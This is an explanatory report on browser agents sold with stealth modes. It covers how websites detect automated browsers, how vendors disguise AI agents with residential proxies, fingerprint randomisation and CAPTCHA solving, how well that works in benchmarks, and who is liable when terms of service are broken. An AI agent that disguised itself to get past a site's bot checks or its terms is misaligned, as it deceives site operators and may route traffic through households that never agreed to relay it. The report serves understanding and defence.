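# Browser agents with stealth modes, and who answers for broken terms of service

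## What are these services, and who takes part?

A browser agent is software in which an AI model reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a task for someone, such as booking a flight or filling in a form. A small industry now rents browsers to these agents by the hour. Many websites try to turn automated visitors away, so many of these products come with a stealth mode that makes an automated browser look like an ordinary person's. Some websites also forbid automated visitors in their terms of service, the contract that a site offers its visitors or account holders. When a disguised agent breaks those terms, several companies and at least one person have played a part, and courts have only begun to decide which of them is responsible.

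### How a program comes to use a browser

When a person opens a web page, the browser sends a request to the site's server, which sends back the page's text and code. The browser then fetches the images and scripts the page needs, runs the scripts and displays the result. Each request comes from an IP address, the number of an internet connection, which often shows whether the connection belongs to a household or a data centre. The request also includes a user-agent string, a line of text in which the browser identifies itself. If the person has logged in before, it also includes a cookie, a string of characters that the site issued at login and now uses to identify the account.

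Developers have long used scripts to control browsers without a person at the keyboard, mainly to test websites or to copy data from them ("scraping"). They often use a headless browser, one with no visible window. *Browserbase* (Dhami, 2025), a company profile for the investment-research publisher Contrary Research, quotes the vendor as saying that such a browser still "loads and interacts with pages exactly like a regular web browser does".

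An older script that looked for a button by its name in the page's code failed as soon as the site renamed the button. A program that uses an AI model works in a loop instead. It sends the model the task and a picture or text outline of the page, the model returns the next action, and the program performs it and sends back the changed page. Dhami describes how this works in Stagehand, Browserbase's free toolkit for developers. The developer writes an instruction in plain English, such as to click the green Submit button, and a language model matches it to something on the page. If the click fails, the toolkit tries another way of finding the button, and if that fails too, it can ask the model for a new plan.

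### Buying a kettle

Suppose someone asks an AI shopping assistant to find a kettle for under $40 and buy it through their account at an online shop. The assistant opens the shop's site, searches, reads the results, puts a kettle in the basket and checks out with the card saved in the account.

The person who wants the kettle is the user. The start-up that wrote the assistant rents browsers from another company, the vendor, instead of running its own, so the start-up is the vendor's customer. The assistant's decisions come from a language model, which a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own servers. The shop is the target site. Many shops also pay an anti-bot service to recognise automated visitors and block them. Browser Use, one of the vendors, says its browsers help with the protections of two such services, Cloudflare and PerimeterX.

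As of November 2026, Browser Use's *Pricing* lists a cost of about four cents for a typical run that finds an item, picks the options and reaches the checkout. That includes the model, the browser and the traffic.

One company may fill several of these roles. Browser Use sells finished agents and its own AI models as well as browsers. Browserbase resells other developers' models at list price, so a customer pays for the model and the browser on one bill. Cloudflare sells protection against bots and also rents out browsers for automation, at nine cents an hour according to its *Introducing pricing for the Browser Rendering API* (2025). The *Kernel* entry in Cloudflare's public directory of bots classes that vendor as an intermediary, meaning that it forwards requests for another agent or a person.

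### Where the browser runs

A local agent browser runs on the user's computer. The best-documented example is Comet, made by the AI search company Perplexity, because Amazon sued over it in November 2025. The digital-rights group EFF and four other organisations filed a brief supporting Perplexity, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026). It describes Comet as an ordinary browser with an "Assistant" inside it, both running on the user's machine, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers that decide what to do next. The brief is advocacy, but the appeals court accepted its technical account and, as EFF reports, said that it "articulates the nature of the system most clearly".

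If the user buys the kettle with Comet, the browser requests the shop's page over the user's home connection and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes a description of this step from the case. The servers send back an instruction, such as to type "kettle" into the search box. The Assistant types it, and the browser sends the resulting request to the shop. This process repeats until the order is complete, and Perplexity's servers never contact the shop.

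The login also stays on the user's machine. According to EFF, only the browser handles the password, and it stores the shop's cookie on the user's device, as Chrome or Firefox would. But Amazon alleged that Comet routed private account information to Perplexity's servers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). The two accounts may be compatible, because the brief concedes that Comet can reach private details when a page displays them, and a screenshot of a checkout page may well show a name and address.

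A cloud browser runs on the vendor's servers, and the customer's agent controls it remotely. When the start-up's program requests a browser, the vendor starts one and, as Kernel explains for its own service, returns a web address through which the program can control it. The shop then sends its pages to the vendor's machine. The program sends what the browser displays to the model developer's servers, receives the next action and relays it to the browser. The user's phone or laptop may never exchange data with the shop.

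Without further measures, the shop would therefore receive a request from a data centre, which is unusual for a shopper. To avoid this, vendors offer residential proxies, which are relays that make traffic appear to come from a household's internet connection. The household may have no connection to the user. The cloud browser also needs access to the user's account. Some vendors save a profile with the cookies from an earlier login, so that the agent starts out logged in. Steel lets a person take over the remote browser to make a payment or enter a two-factor code before the agent continues.

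| | Local agent browser | Cloud browser |
|---|---|---|
| Whose machine sends the request to the shop | The user's | The vendor's |
| Connection that the shop sees | The user's own | A data centre or a residential proxy |
| Where the login cookie sits | On the user's device | On the vendor's servers |
| Who decides the next click | An AI model on a company's servers | An AI model on a company's servers |

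In August 2026, the appeals court decided the Amazon case based on the request path, finding that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the outcome may differ for a system whose servers contact the site directly, as those of cloud browsers do.

Which of the two designs a product uses depends more on how it is set up than on its brand. Browser Use's free program, Browser Harness, can control either the Chrome already on a user's computer, at no charge, or one of the company's cloud browsers, for six cents an hour. Stagehand also works both ways. Steel and Browserless publish versions of their software that customers can run on their own machines, in which case the customer's server sends the requests. Even Perplexity has been involved with both designs. Dhami lists it among Browserbase's notable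 customers as of August 2025, but doesn't say what it used the service for.

### The market

Besides Browserbase and Browser Use, the vendors include Anchor Browser, Kernel, Steel, Hyperbrowser and Browserless. They charge mainly for browser time and for traffic, and some also charge for each CAPTCHA that they solve. (A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, which a site shows before it lets a visitor continue.)

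Browser time costs little. Anchor Browser charges five cents an hour plus a cent for each browser started, and Browserbase charges ten or twelve cents an hour beyond the hours in its monthly plans. Kernel's *Pricing* lists rates that work out to about six cents an hour for a headless browser and 48 cents for one with a visible window, which gets eight times the memory. Traffic can cost more. Browser Use charges $5 a gigabyte for traffic through home connections, which makes a browser look like a household user's. That is twenty-five times the $0.20 it charges for a direct connection, which looks like a server. Hyperbrowser's *Pricing* listed proxy traffic at $10 a gigabyte in July 2025. Browserless sells units that customers spend on everything, and it charges six units per megabyte of residential traffic and ten per solved CAPTCHA. Ten units cost roughly one cent on its paid plans with annual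 billing.

| Vendor | Browser hour | Proxy traffic, per GB | Stealth and CAPTCHA solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browserbase | $0.10–0.12 | $10–12 | Basic stealth and CAPTCHA solving from $20 a month; advanced stealth on custom plans |
| Browser Use | $0.06 | $5 | Both included |
| Anchor Browser | $0.05 | $8 | "Web Unlocker" at $0.005 per page |
| Kernel | $0.06–0.48 | Not listed | Stealth on every plan, including the free one |
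| Hyperbrowser | $0.10 | $10 | Basic stealth on the free plan; CAPTCHA solving from $30 a month |
| Browserless | About $0.08–0.15 | About $4–7.50 | CAPTCHA solving on every plan, including the free one |

Steel charges for the same things by usage. In *Simpler pricing, built for how agents run*, Hussien announced that new customers would get $30 of credit and could unlock CAPTCHA solving with a $10 deposit. The anti-bot features, which Hussien called "the part that makes Steel useful", had previously required a subscription.

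The only figures on volume come from the companies themselves. Browserbase's *Docs writing and positioning guide*, which sets rules for its documentation writers, approves two figures for public use, more than 35 million browser sessions a month and 10,000 customers. If the monthly figure is right, growth has been fast, since Dhami put the company's all-time total at a little over 50 million sessions by mid-2025. Steel also gives a figure of 35 million, but for all the sessions it has ever served, along with 1.5 million browser hours, or about two and a half minutes a session. A session is one browser started and stopped, so session counts do not measure the number of people or purchases, and they may include plain scripts with no AI model behind them.

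Much of what the vendors advertise is routine office work. Browserbase lists filing registrations and paying invoices on government and business portals, checking licences and property titles against official records, and collecting a company's own receipts and statements from its suppliers' sites. It also offers access to payroll and patient accounts with their owners' authorisation. Hyperbrowser's *Browser Infrastructure for your AI Apps and Agents* lists testing and form filling alongside scraping. Dhami mentions a dentist who tried to automate an insurer's claims portal. Such portals seldom offer an API, which would let programs exchange data with the site directly, so without a browser agent an employee has to click through the pages by hand.

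Testing one's own website raises no question of permission. The other uses do, because a site may forbid robots to fetch a person's records even if that person is fully entitled to them. Shopping raises the question too, and Steel advertises assistants that "fill a cart on a shopper's behalf". Browserbase's guide for its writers bars promotional pages and demos about banks, streaming, event tickets and LinkedIn, among others, but it doesn't govern how customers use the service.

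### What a site asks for, and what it gets

A website that does not want agents has a few ways to tell them so or turn them away. It can publish a robots.txt file stating which automated visitors it wants where, though following the file is voluntary. It can also reject unwanted software based on the user-agent string, but this works only with honest visitors because the sender writes the string. Browserless' *Bot Detection Overview*, for example, describes "User Agent Masking" that matches the string to real browser traffic. The website can also ban automation in its terms of service, which may have legal force but does not block agents from the site, as an anti-bot service is meant to do.

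Stealth products are built to get past that service. Browserless promises automated browsers "indistinguishable from real users". Hyperbrowser offers to "bypass bot detection and stay undetected", and Steel offers a browser that "reads as a person's, not a bot's". In its guide, Browserbase tells its writers to call the feature "Verified" and never "Stealth Mode", saying that identity is stronger than stealth. The comparison table on its price page still has a row for Stealth Mode. Browserbase also advises customers to review a site's terms of service, and to check robots.txt where it applies, before their agents visit. On the same documentation page, it offers them residential proxies and CAPTCHA solving.

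A site can also have this problem with products that aren't stealth products. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products did not have permission to use the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray write that Perplexity declined to adopt a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon later alleged that the Assistant's requests resembled ordinary browsing and that its use breached the store's terms.

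Suppose the kettle shop bans automated purchases. The user accepted the shop's terms when opening the account, perhaps years before such assistants existed, and has probably never heard of the vendor. The start-up may not have chosen stealth mode, since Browser Use, for example, turns on stealth and residential proxies by default. The vendor built the stealth mode before anyone had named this shop, and the model developer supplied a model that chose each click based on the page displayed. If the stealth mode worked, the shop's records show an ordinary customer buying a kettle.

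## How do websites recognise an automated browser, and what does a stealth mode change?

The kettle shop can tell a browser agent from a shopper by the internet address behind the request, the way the browser opened the connection, the technical traits that a script on the page can read, traces of automation software, and the visitor's typing and mouse movement. The shop sees the address first. Typing and mouse movement take longer to collect, and a stealth mode is least effective at disguising them.

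Much of the public evidence comes from decoy websites that researchers built to record their visitors. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) sent six AI agents and six older automation tools to a set of such sites in January and February 2026, and compared the results with visits the researchers made by hand from two Linux laptops. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) put seven agents through mock flight-booking, shopping and forum pages, 1,000 runs each, and had 56 students do the same tasks on their own computers. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) recorded 30 runs each by six agents and one session each by 30 people, all on a laptop belonging to the researchers. Only the students' visits reflect much of the variety in people's computers, which matters for some of the findings below.

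### The internet address

Every IP address belongs to a network run by some organisation, such as a home internet provider, a university or a cloud company. Companies sell databases that label addresses by type and by any record of suspicious traffic. When Fayolle and colleagues looked up the addresses that ChatGPT Agent had used, the database classed 88% of them as data-centre addresses and 14% as abusive. Some people also shop through a data centre, for instance over a company network or a VPN, so such an address is evidence of an automated browser but not proof.

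An IP address with a good reputation can also outweigh other signs of automation. The same researchers sent crude page-copying programs, whose user-agent strings identified them as such, to a site behind Cloudflare's free bot protection. Cloudflare let them in, and the researchers believe it did so because the requests came from university addresses with a good reputation.

Browserless calls IP address reputation and browser fingerprint the "two primary factors" in detection, and says that using a residential address is often more effective than masking the fingerprint alone. Its data-centre addresses are cheaper and faster than residential ones, but sites detect them more easily. Browser Use offers residential proxies in more than 195 countries, so a customer can choose where a session appears to come from.

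A stealth mode may not work as described. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Browser Use's ordinary cloud browsers connected from 35 networks, and a database classed only 2% of their IP addresses as belonging to data centres. With stealth mode on, it classed 98% as data-centre addresses and also flagged 98% as abusive. The researchers could not tell whether this was a mistake or deliberate.

Address lists also have a weakness, because people and bots share networks. For *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues bought visits from 20 sellers of supposedly undetectable bot traffic in autumn 2023. About 83% of the requests came from networks on public lists of suspect networks, yet two commercial anti-bot services let many of them through. The researchers suspect that the services avoid blocking whole networks because real users are on them too. A commercial list of individual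 bad addresses covered only about 16% of the traffic.

### Whose homes the addresses belong to

A residential proxy needs a program on a device in the home that accepts a stranger's traffic and forwards it through the household's connection. The companies that run these networks therefore need code on millions of devices, and they get much of it there through an SDK, a ready-made component that app developers build into their own products. Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) quotes Google's security researchers as saying that the app still works as intended, while the SDK turns the device into an exit point for other people's traffic.

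Residential proxy networks can run through off-brand electronics such as digital picture frames, Android streaming boxes, phone and television apps, browser extensions and pirated games, according to Whittaker (2026) in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*. The Digital Citizens Alliance, an advocacy group, says proxy services use twenty million US IP connections and that many of the owners may not know, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*.

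Some households agree to this, at least formally. "Bandwidth-sharing" apps offer a little money, a free VPN or an app without adverts in return for use of the connection. A survey cited in *The Hidden Risks of Bandwidth Sharing* (Coppock, 2026) found that 29% of US consumers have at some point installed such an app. In *Your IP, Their Traffic*, Corrons and Rubín (2026) argue that the offer sounds harmless because the connection is idle most of the time, and that people may not realise that strangers' traffic will leave under their address. Corrons and Rubín work for Gen, which sells security software and so benefits from such worries, but it is hard to dispute that a person may agree to share "unused bandwidth" without knowing that shopping bots or people breaking into bank accounts will use their address.

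Other households never agreed to be part of a proxy network. In *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group describes devices that carried the proxy code before anyone bought them, and users who unknowingly downloaded apps with the code hidden inside. Krebs (2026) explains in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* that many no-name television boxes either come with proxy software or require the owner to install it before they will play the pirated films they were sold for.

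The network in that last article, NetNut, belonged to Alarum Technologies, a Nasdaq-listed Israeli company. In June 2026 three security firms linked it to Popa, a collection of at least two million compromised devices. Alarum denied running a botnet and said that users consented to sharing their bandwidth, according to Security Affairs' *Law enforcement operation disrupted Malicious Residential Proxy Networks NetNut*. Researchers who tested apps containing the software reported no clear consent. On 2 July the FBI, with industry partners, seized hundreds of NetNut's domains. Google disabled the accounts NetNut used to control devices and set Android's built-in protection to switch off apps with NetNut's code.

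Google had moved against a larger network, IPIDEA, in January 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google took legal action to bring down dozens of domains, and that IPIDEA's own website, which had advertised 6.1 million addresses updated daily, went offline. *The Light Is Blinking Red*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that IPIDEA sold its connections under 13 brands and that Google removed hundreds of apps containing IPIDEA's code from Android. In one week that month, Google had seen more than 550 groups of attackers using IPIDEA's addresses. Whittaker reports that in the summer the television makers LG and Samsung banned proxy software from their app stores after researchers found many apps with it.

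These actions removed millions of devices from the market, but the trade continues. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed that an operator who loses devices buys capacity from competitors and carries on as a reseller. It also has "high confidence" that many popular proxy brands were selling NetNut's connections under their own names. Google did not name any cloud-browser vendor as a NetNut customer in its statement, but even an honest vendor that buys from a reseller may be unable to find out whose home connections it is using, or on what terms.

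Some of the harm falls on the household. Its provider may block the connection, and websites may treat its own visits as suspicious because of what strangers did from the same address. Intruders can also use the proxy to reach other devices in the home. One security chief told Whittaker that no legitimate use of these networks justifies the harm. Even if filling in an insurer's form harms nobody, as browser vendors would presumably answer, the household may not have agreed to relay it.

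### The connection and the request

Before a server sends a page over a secure connection, it and the browser agree on how to encrypt the data. The browser first sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference, along with optional features. The contents of this message depend on the software that sends it, so an anti-bot service can reduce them to a short code, called a fingerprint, and compare it with the codes of known browsers and tools.

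A simple copying program that claims to be Chrome in its user-agent string fails this comparison because its opening message looks nothing like Chrome's. Browser agents do better because most run a real browser. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents running on their own laptops often had the same connection fingerprint as a person using Chrome on the same laptop. Most cloud products had at least one fingerprint that no other tool in the study shared. ChatGPT Agent, for example, listed 28 encryption methods but only 12 optional features. This combination was unusual, and the researchers could recognise the agent from its connection fingerprint alone.

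The order of the list also varied among the six agents that Kang and colleagues studied. Two listed one family of encryption methods first and four listed another, although all six used Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome and Edge are built. Chromium chooses the order according to whether the processor has built-in support for one of the methods. The difference therefore probably reflects the machine the agent ran on, not the agent itself, and could disappear if the vendor moved to other servers.

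The browser then sends the request's headers, short lines of information that include the user-agent string. In the same study, the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents sent headers that named a headless version of Chrome and omitted the one that lists a visitor's preferred languages. The free version of Browser Use handled both better, but in 89% of its requests, the headers that describe the request's purpose were inconsistent with one another. A person's browser requests an embedded image because a page contains it, so it would not send headers indicating that no page prompted the request.

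Stealth products change less here than their sellers suggest. Masking the user-agent string alters only one header, and Fayolle and colleagues found that the stealth modes they tested left the opening message of the connection largely unchanged.

### The browser fingerprint

Once the page has loaded, its scripts can read technical traits of the browser. A browser fingerprint is the combination of traits by which a site can recognise a browser or a class of browsers. It typically includes the installed fonts, screen size, languages, time zone, amount of memory and number of processor cores. Venugopalan and colleagues used a common free library that collects more than thirty such traits.

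Some of the most revealing traits come from how a browser draws. A script has the browser draw text or a three-dimensional shape, often out of sight, and reads back the pixels. The graphics card, its driver and the fonts slightly affect the picture, so two computers with different hardware will usually produce pictures that look the same to a person but differ in some pixels. The script can reduce each picture to a code.

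Automated browsers stand out on this layer because they run on servers, usually as many copies of the same set-up. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, which no other tool in their study had, and 13 processor cores, which is unusual for a home computer. A person's laptop may also have an unusual fingerprint, but thousands of unrelated visitors would not share it.

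Browser Use says it randomises drawing results, fonts and other traits for each session "to appear as a real user". It also keeps the browser window at a fixed size by default, because resizing makes the browser easier to detect. The company adds that fingerprint test results vary with the browser version and target site.

Fayolle and colleagues sorted visits into the right category 93% of the time from browser traits alone, whereas Wang and colleagues found these traits of limited use when several agents shared a fingerprint. The studies' different setups help explain the gap. The 93% largely reflects how well the traits distinguish one product from another, and the people in that comparison were the researchers on their two laptops. Wang and colleagues had students on many machines, and some of their agents ran in the same browser on the same computer. A fingerprint identifies a browser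 installation, so if the kettle buyer's assistant works inside the buyer's own Chrome, most of what the script reads is true of the buyer's computer.

### Traces of the automation software

Programs usually control browsers through automation libraries, which leave traces that websites can detect. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes the main ones. Browsers have a standard property that pages can read, and it is often set to "true" when a program is in control. Some libraries also insert their own functions into the page, where a script can find them. An agent that runs as a browser extension may be recognisable by the extension's identifier or by files it loads.

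The standard property alone was enough to expose the three older automation libraries that Fayolle and colleagues tested. Many agents are built on one of these libraries, so one of the first things a stealth mode does is hide the traces. Browserless has a separate product for sites that look for automation libraries. It says the product works through the browser's native interfaces, "leaving no library traces". ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, adds a digital signature to its requests so that sites can confirm whose agent it is.

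### Why a disguise contradicts itself

Crawl4AI, a free toolkit for AI-driven browsing, shows how a disguise can backfire. In the study by Fayolle and colleagues, it ran on version 145 of Chromium but sent the site a user-agent string with an older version number. A script on the page then read the true version through a second channel, which the toolkit had not altered. Many people use old browsers, so neither version is suspicious on its own. But an ordinary browser reports the same version through both channels, so the mismatch shows that the user-agent string was altered.

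The same check works between layers. A user-agent string may name Chrome while the opening message of the connection comes from a simple download program. A browser may report one operating system while its fonts belong to another. The site can use the mismatch without identifying which value is false, because no ordinary device would produce both values.

Venugopalan and colleagues turned this idea into a method. Real devices have a limited number of combinations of traits, because manufacturers sell only so many models, while bots that invent their traits produce far more. The researchers counted the combinations that appeared in bot traffic for pairs of traits and looked for pairs with more than real devices could explain. From these they wrote rules that an anti-bot service could apply to new visitors. They also looked for suspicious changes between visits from what should be one device,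 such as a new processor, which is much rarer than a new browser version.

This last check may be a problem for products that randomise fingerprints and also save logins. A cookie normally stays on the device that received it. If the start-up's assistant returns to the kettle shop with last week's cookie but reports a different, made-up graphics card, the shop has a reason to be suspicious that it wouldn't have with a new visitor.

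It also helps explain why stealth modes, according to Fayolle and colleagues, often make an agent easier to detect. Crawl4AI's stealth mode overrides some of the browser's own properties and falsely reports which website the visitor came from. Each change has to be consistent with everything the mode leaves unchanged.

Some vendors now maintain their own version of Chromium. Altering the source code lets them change a value where the browser produces it, so every method of reading that value gives the same result. Stealth code added to a finished browser changes one response at a time, and a website's script may find the real value another way. Browser Use runs all its cloud sessions in what it calls "a hardened Chromium fork" (a fork is a separately maintained copy of a program).

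A fork cannot change the reputation of an IP address or affect how an AI model fills in a form. The vendor must also keep the fork up to date with Chrome, which updates automatically on most people's computers. In early 2026, ChatGPT Agent reported version 141 when the Chrome on the researchers' laptops was at 144, and the old version was one of the traits that identified it.

### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

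Scripts on a page can record when each key goes down and up, where the pointer moves and how the page scrolls. Wang and colleagues could use these records to distinguish their seven agents from the students, and from one another, far more reliably than they could with browser traits. Some agents pasted whole phrases where a person would type them. Others filled a field without any keystrokes, or deleted what they had entered and typed it again. The pointer often jumped to a button without crossing the space in between, and some agents scrolled in instant jumps.

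Much of this depends on how an agent reads the page. An agent that works from the page's code can put text directly into a field or press a button without moving a pointer to it. One that works from screenshots has to aim and type more as a person does. In recordings by Kang and colleagues, the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents, which work from screenshots, produced between 40 and 70 keystrokes a session, while Skyvern and AutoGen produced almost none, although they also submitted text. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had nearly identical connections and headers, but their behaviour distinguished them from one another.

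Behaviour is especially important for detecting local agent browsers, because the address, the connection and the hardware all belong to the user. But it has drawbacks as evidence. A site gets the address with the first request, but it has no behaviour to judge until the visitor does something, and an agent that only reads one page does very little. People also sometimes behave like software, such as when a password manager fills in a whole form at once. And both studies used tasks that the researchers had designed, with agents that made no particular effort to move like people.

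Venugopalan and colleagues cite earlier bots that imitated human keystrokes and mouse paths, and Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people. But the stealth overviews of Browser Use and Browserless focus on addresses, fingerprints and CAPTCHAs, and contain no specific claims about typing or pointer movement.

### From signals to a decision

An anti-bot service has to decide quickly, from a browser's traits, whether a visitor is a person or a bot. Venugopalan and colleagues describe how two commercial services, DataDome and BotD, do this. The website adds the service's script to its pages. The script collects the browser's traits and sends them to the service's servers, which return a decision. DataDome advertises that this takes less than two milliseconds. The companies don't publish how they weigh the traits. The researchers could observe which traits each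 script read, but had to infer from the decisions which ones counted.

These services generally combine fixed rules with machine learning. Rules can handle the plain cases, such as a browser that identifies itself as automated. For other visitors, a statistical model trained on earlier visits estimates how likely it is that the visitor is a bot. Such a model can combine several weak signals into a more accurate estimate. When Fayolle and colleagues trained one on their own visits, it identified the kind of visitor correctly 60% of the time from the address alone and 45% from the connection fingerprint alone. Accuracy rose to 81% with both, and to 99% when browser traits were added. The address places the visitor on a network and the fingerprint narrows down the software, so each rules out candidates that the other leaves.

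The result is often a score, which the site compares with thresholds. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, shows the visitor no puzzle and bases its score on pointer movement, cookies and the device's history. At the kettle shop, a regular customer with an old cookie, a home IP address and a consistent browser would get a good score and notice nothing. A visitor from a data centre whose browser details contradict each other would probably get an error page. The start-up's cloud browser, with a household IP address but no history and an unusual way of filling the basket, might score somewhere in between.

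In these doubtful cases, a site can challenge the visitor with a CAPTCHA or make the browser do a calculation that takes very little computing for one shopper but a lot for someone who opens thousands of pages. Cloudflare's Turnstile checks the browser in the background and may never ask the visitor to do anything. A site can also slow a visitor down instead of refusing access. The outcome isn't always clear, even to the agent's operator. In one test, Turnstile left ChatGPT Agent on the verification page indefinitely without admitting or rejecting it.

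A site sets its thresholds according to which mistake it can better tolerate, blocking a real user or admitting a bot. Venugopalan and colleagues' consistency rules caught close to half of the bot traffic that had slipped past the two services, but they also misjudged about 3% of real users' traffic. DataDome advertises a false alarm rate of 0.01%, which is one false alarm for every 10,000 visits by real customers, compared with roughly 300 under the rules. A shop that blocked everyone the rules flagged would turn away paying customers, so it has good reason to challenge flagged visitors instead, or to let some bots through.

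No score threshold can separate a welcome agent from an unwelcome one if both use the same product. A cloud browser sent by the kettle buyer may have the same fingerprint and the same kind of IP address as one sent by a ticket tout or an account thief. The score only estimates whether software is controlling the browser, not who sent it or whether that person was entitled to use the account.

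## How often does stealth work?

In the vendors' own tests, protected sites let cloud browsers in on 40% to 100% of visits, depending on the product, the sites and who ran the test. University researchers could identify almost every browser agent they studied. The vendors counted how often a page opened, while the researchers counted how often a classifier recognised the visitor. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a site that can recognise an agent may still let it in.

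### Browser Use's two tests

In *We Stealth Benchmarked Every Major Cloud Browser Provider*, Mato describes a test that Browser Use published in March 2026. The company started from 300,000 security checks that its customers' agents had run into, and picked 71 well-known sites where agents were often blocked. Cloudflare protected 23 of them, PerimeterX 18, DataDome 13 and Akamai 8. On each site the agent had to search, open a page and read a link, without logging in. A language model then judged only whether the site had blocked the visit, and a page that failed to load counted as a block. The company tested every vendor's browser several times, with the same agent and model.

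Browser Use's own browser came first with 81%, and Hyperbrowser's came last with 40%. Mato also tried plain, undisguised Chromium from a data centre. It got through 2% of the time when headless and 50% with a visible window, beating Steel, Browserbase and Hyperbrowser. On these sites, a customer of those three might have done better with a free browser on a rented server. But Mato doesn't say which plans or settings the test used for the rivals.

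Browser Use ran a different test on 25 September 2026, described in its *The browser that gets through* (2026). Each browser made two visits of up to 60 seconds to each of 100 sites. A model that saw the page but not the browser's name decided whether the real site had loaded. Browser Use's browser loaded the real site on 90.5% of visits, or 84% with its CAPTCHA solver switched off. A rerun on the same day, listed in the company's *Benchmarks*, gave similar figures for most vendors.

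| | March 2026, 71 sites | September 2026, 100 sites | September rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 81% | 90.5% | 90% |
| Anchor Browser | 77% | 82% | 85% |
| Kernel | 67% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Browserbase | 42% | 78.5% | 78% |
| Browserless | Not tested | 77.5% | 83% |
| Steel | 47% | 74.5% | 74% |
| Hyperbrowser | 40% | 73.5% | 72% |
| Chrome or Chromium with a visible window | 50% | Not tested | Not tested |
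| Chrome with a US proxy | Not tested | 14% | Not listed |
| Headless Chrome or Chromium | 2% | 3% | Not listed |

Browser Use acknowledges that it chose sites for the September test where its own browser had got through before and Chrome with a US proxy had not, which is the test's main weakness. It also tested its rivals on their standard plans, and at least one of them, Browserbase, keeps its advanced stealth for customers on custom plans.

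The company picked sites that had admitted Browser Use and blocked Chrome with a proxy. If sites always treated the same browser the same way, Browser Use would have scored 100% and Chrome with a proxy 0%. They scored 90.5% and 14%, so a site may well block a browser one day and admit it another. Because of how the company picked the sites, the 90.5% is probably higher than Browser Use would score on protected sites chosen by somebody else.

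Browserbase's scores of 42% and 78.5% in the two tests aren't directly comparable. The tests used different sites, and the September test only required the real site to load, whereas the March test had three steps. The September list also left out any site that Browser Use had never got into. Many of those sites probably stop every cloud browser, so leaving them out would raise everybody's score.

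Small gaps within a single test also mean little. In March, Browser Use and Anchor Browser were four points apart, or about three sites out of 71. In September, Browserless went from 77.5% to 83% between two runs on the same day, which moved it from fifth place to a tie for third. With 200 visits, chance can easily shift a score near 80% by five points in either direction. Browser Use's lead of 8.5 points over Anchor Browser in the main run is harder to explain by chance, but it shrank to five in the rerun.

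Even so, the number works as an advertisement. Browser Use's *Stealth browsers that websites treat as a person* illustrates it with a ticket shop that shows headless Chrome an error page and offers the company's browser a seat for $89. The page does tell customers, "We picked the sites."

### Whoever publishes the test tends to win it

Spider (2026), another vendor, reused the March test, which by then had 80 sites, and added its own browser. It reported that its browser came first with 85%, against 81% for Browser Use. In September it ran its browser again and reported 80 out of 80, alongside six-month-old scores for its rivals.

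Spider's breakdown by anti-bot service is more useful than its ranking. In March, Kernel got into every site protected by Akamai but only 31% of those behind PerimeterX. Browser Use got into 93% of the sites behind Cloudflare and 69% of those behind DataDome. Each group of sites is small, but a vendor's overall score clearly depends on the mix of services in the test. For the start-up with the kettle assistant, the service its shops use matters more than a vendor's overall score.

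Anchor Browser came first in a third test, BrowserBench, which it built in November 2025 with the benchmarking company Halluminate (Anchor Browser, *BrowserBench*). When Mato ran BrowserBench, Browser Use also won that test, with 84.8%, and Anchor Browser dropped to third with 76%, just behind Hyperbrowser. In a round-up of such tests, Anchor Browser (2026) admits that "every vendor, Anchor included, is happiest sharing the benchmarks it wins."

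Outsiders can check the scores because Browser Use and Spider both publish their test code and results. But a vendor can adjust its product to a test until it wins, and it has little reason to publish a test it lost.

### Most sites put up less of a fight

BrowserBench is also the best evidence on more ordinary websites. It has 292 tasks on 292 sites, most of them commercial, and each task takes five to 25 steps of finding and reading information. Halluminate ran four vendors' browsers with stealth mode on and off, and counted how many runs failed because of a CAPTCHA or a proxy problem. People graded the results, with a language model as a check.

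| Runs that failed because of a CAPTCHA or proxy problem | Stealth off | Stealth on |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor Browser | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Hyperbrowser | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Browserbase | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Steel | 4.7% | 6.8% |

Even with stealth off, at least 93% of runs met no such obstacle. Stealth mode cut failures by at least half for three vendors, but for Anchor Browser that was a drop from roughly 15 failed tasks in 292 to five. Steel did slightly worse with stealth on, by about six tasks.

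Mato's figures for BrowserBench look much worse, with 15% to 30% of tasks unsuccessful. Mato doesn't define success for this run, but it probably means that the agent finished the task. If so, the failures include wrong answers and agents that got lost, as well as blocks.

Failure rates are low partly because many sites have no strong protection. *Broken Gates* (2026) fetched 350,174 landing pages of popular websites and found code from at least one of four bot-defence services on 35,786 of them, about 10%. The true share of sites with such protection is higher, because many sites only load it on login or sign-up pages. But finding the code on a page doesn't show that the site acts on what the code detects. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) notes that most earlier surveys counted detection scripts without checking whether the sites blocked anyone.

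### What the researchers found

Wang and colleagues tested how well a classifier could tell seven agents apart from one another and from people. They trained it on 80% of their records and tested it on the rest. They report F1 scores, which combine missed and mistaken identifications into one number, where 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.82 with browser traits alone and 0.999 with typing, scrolling and mouse movement. It made no mistakes with both kinds of evidence.

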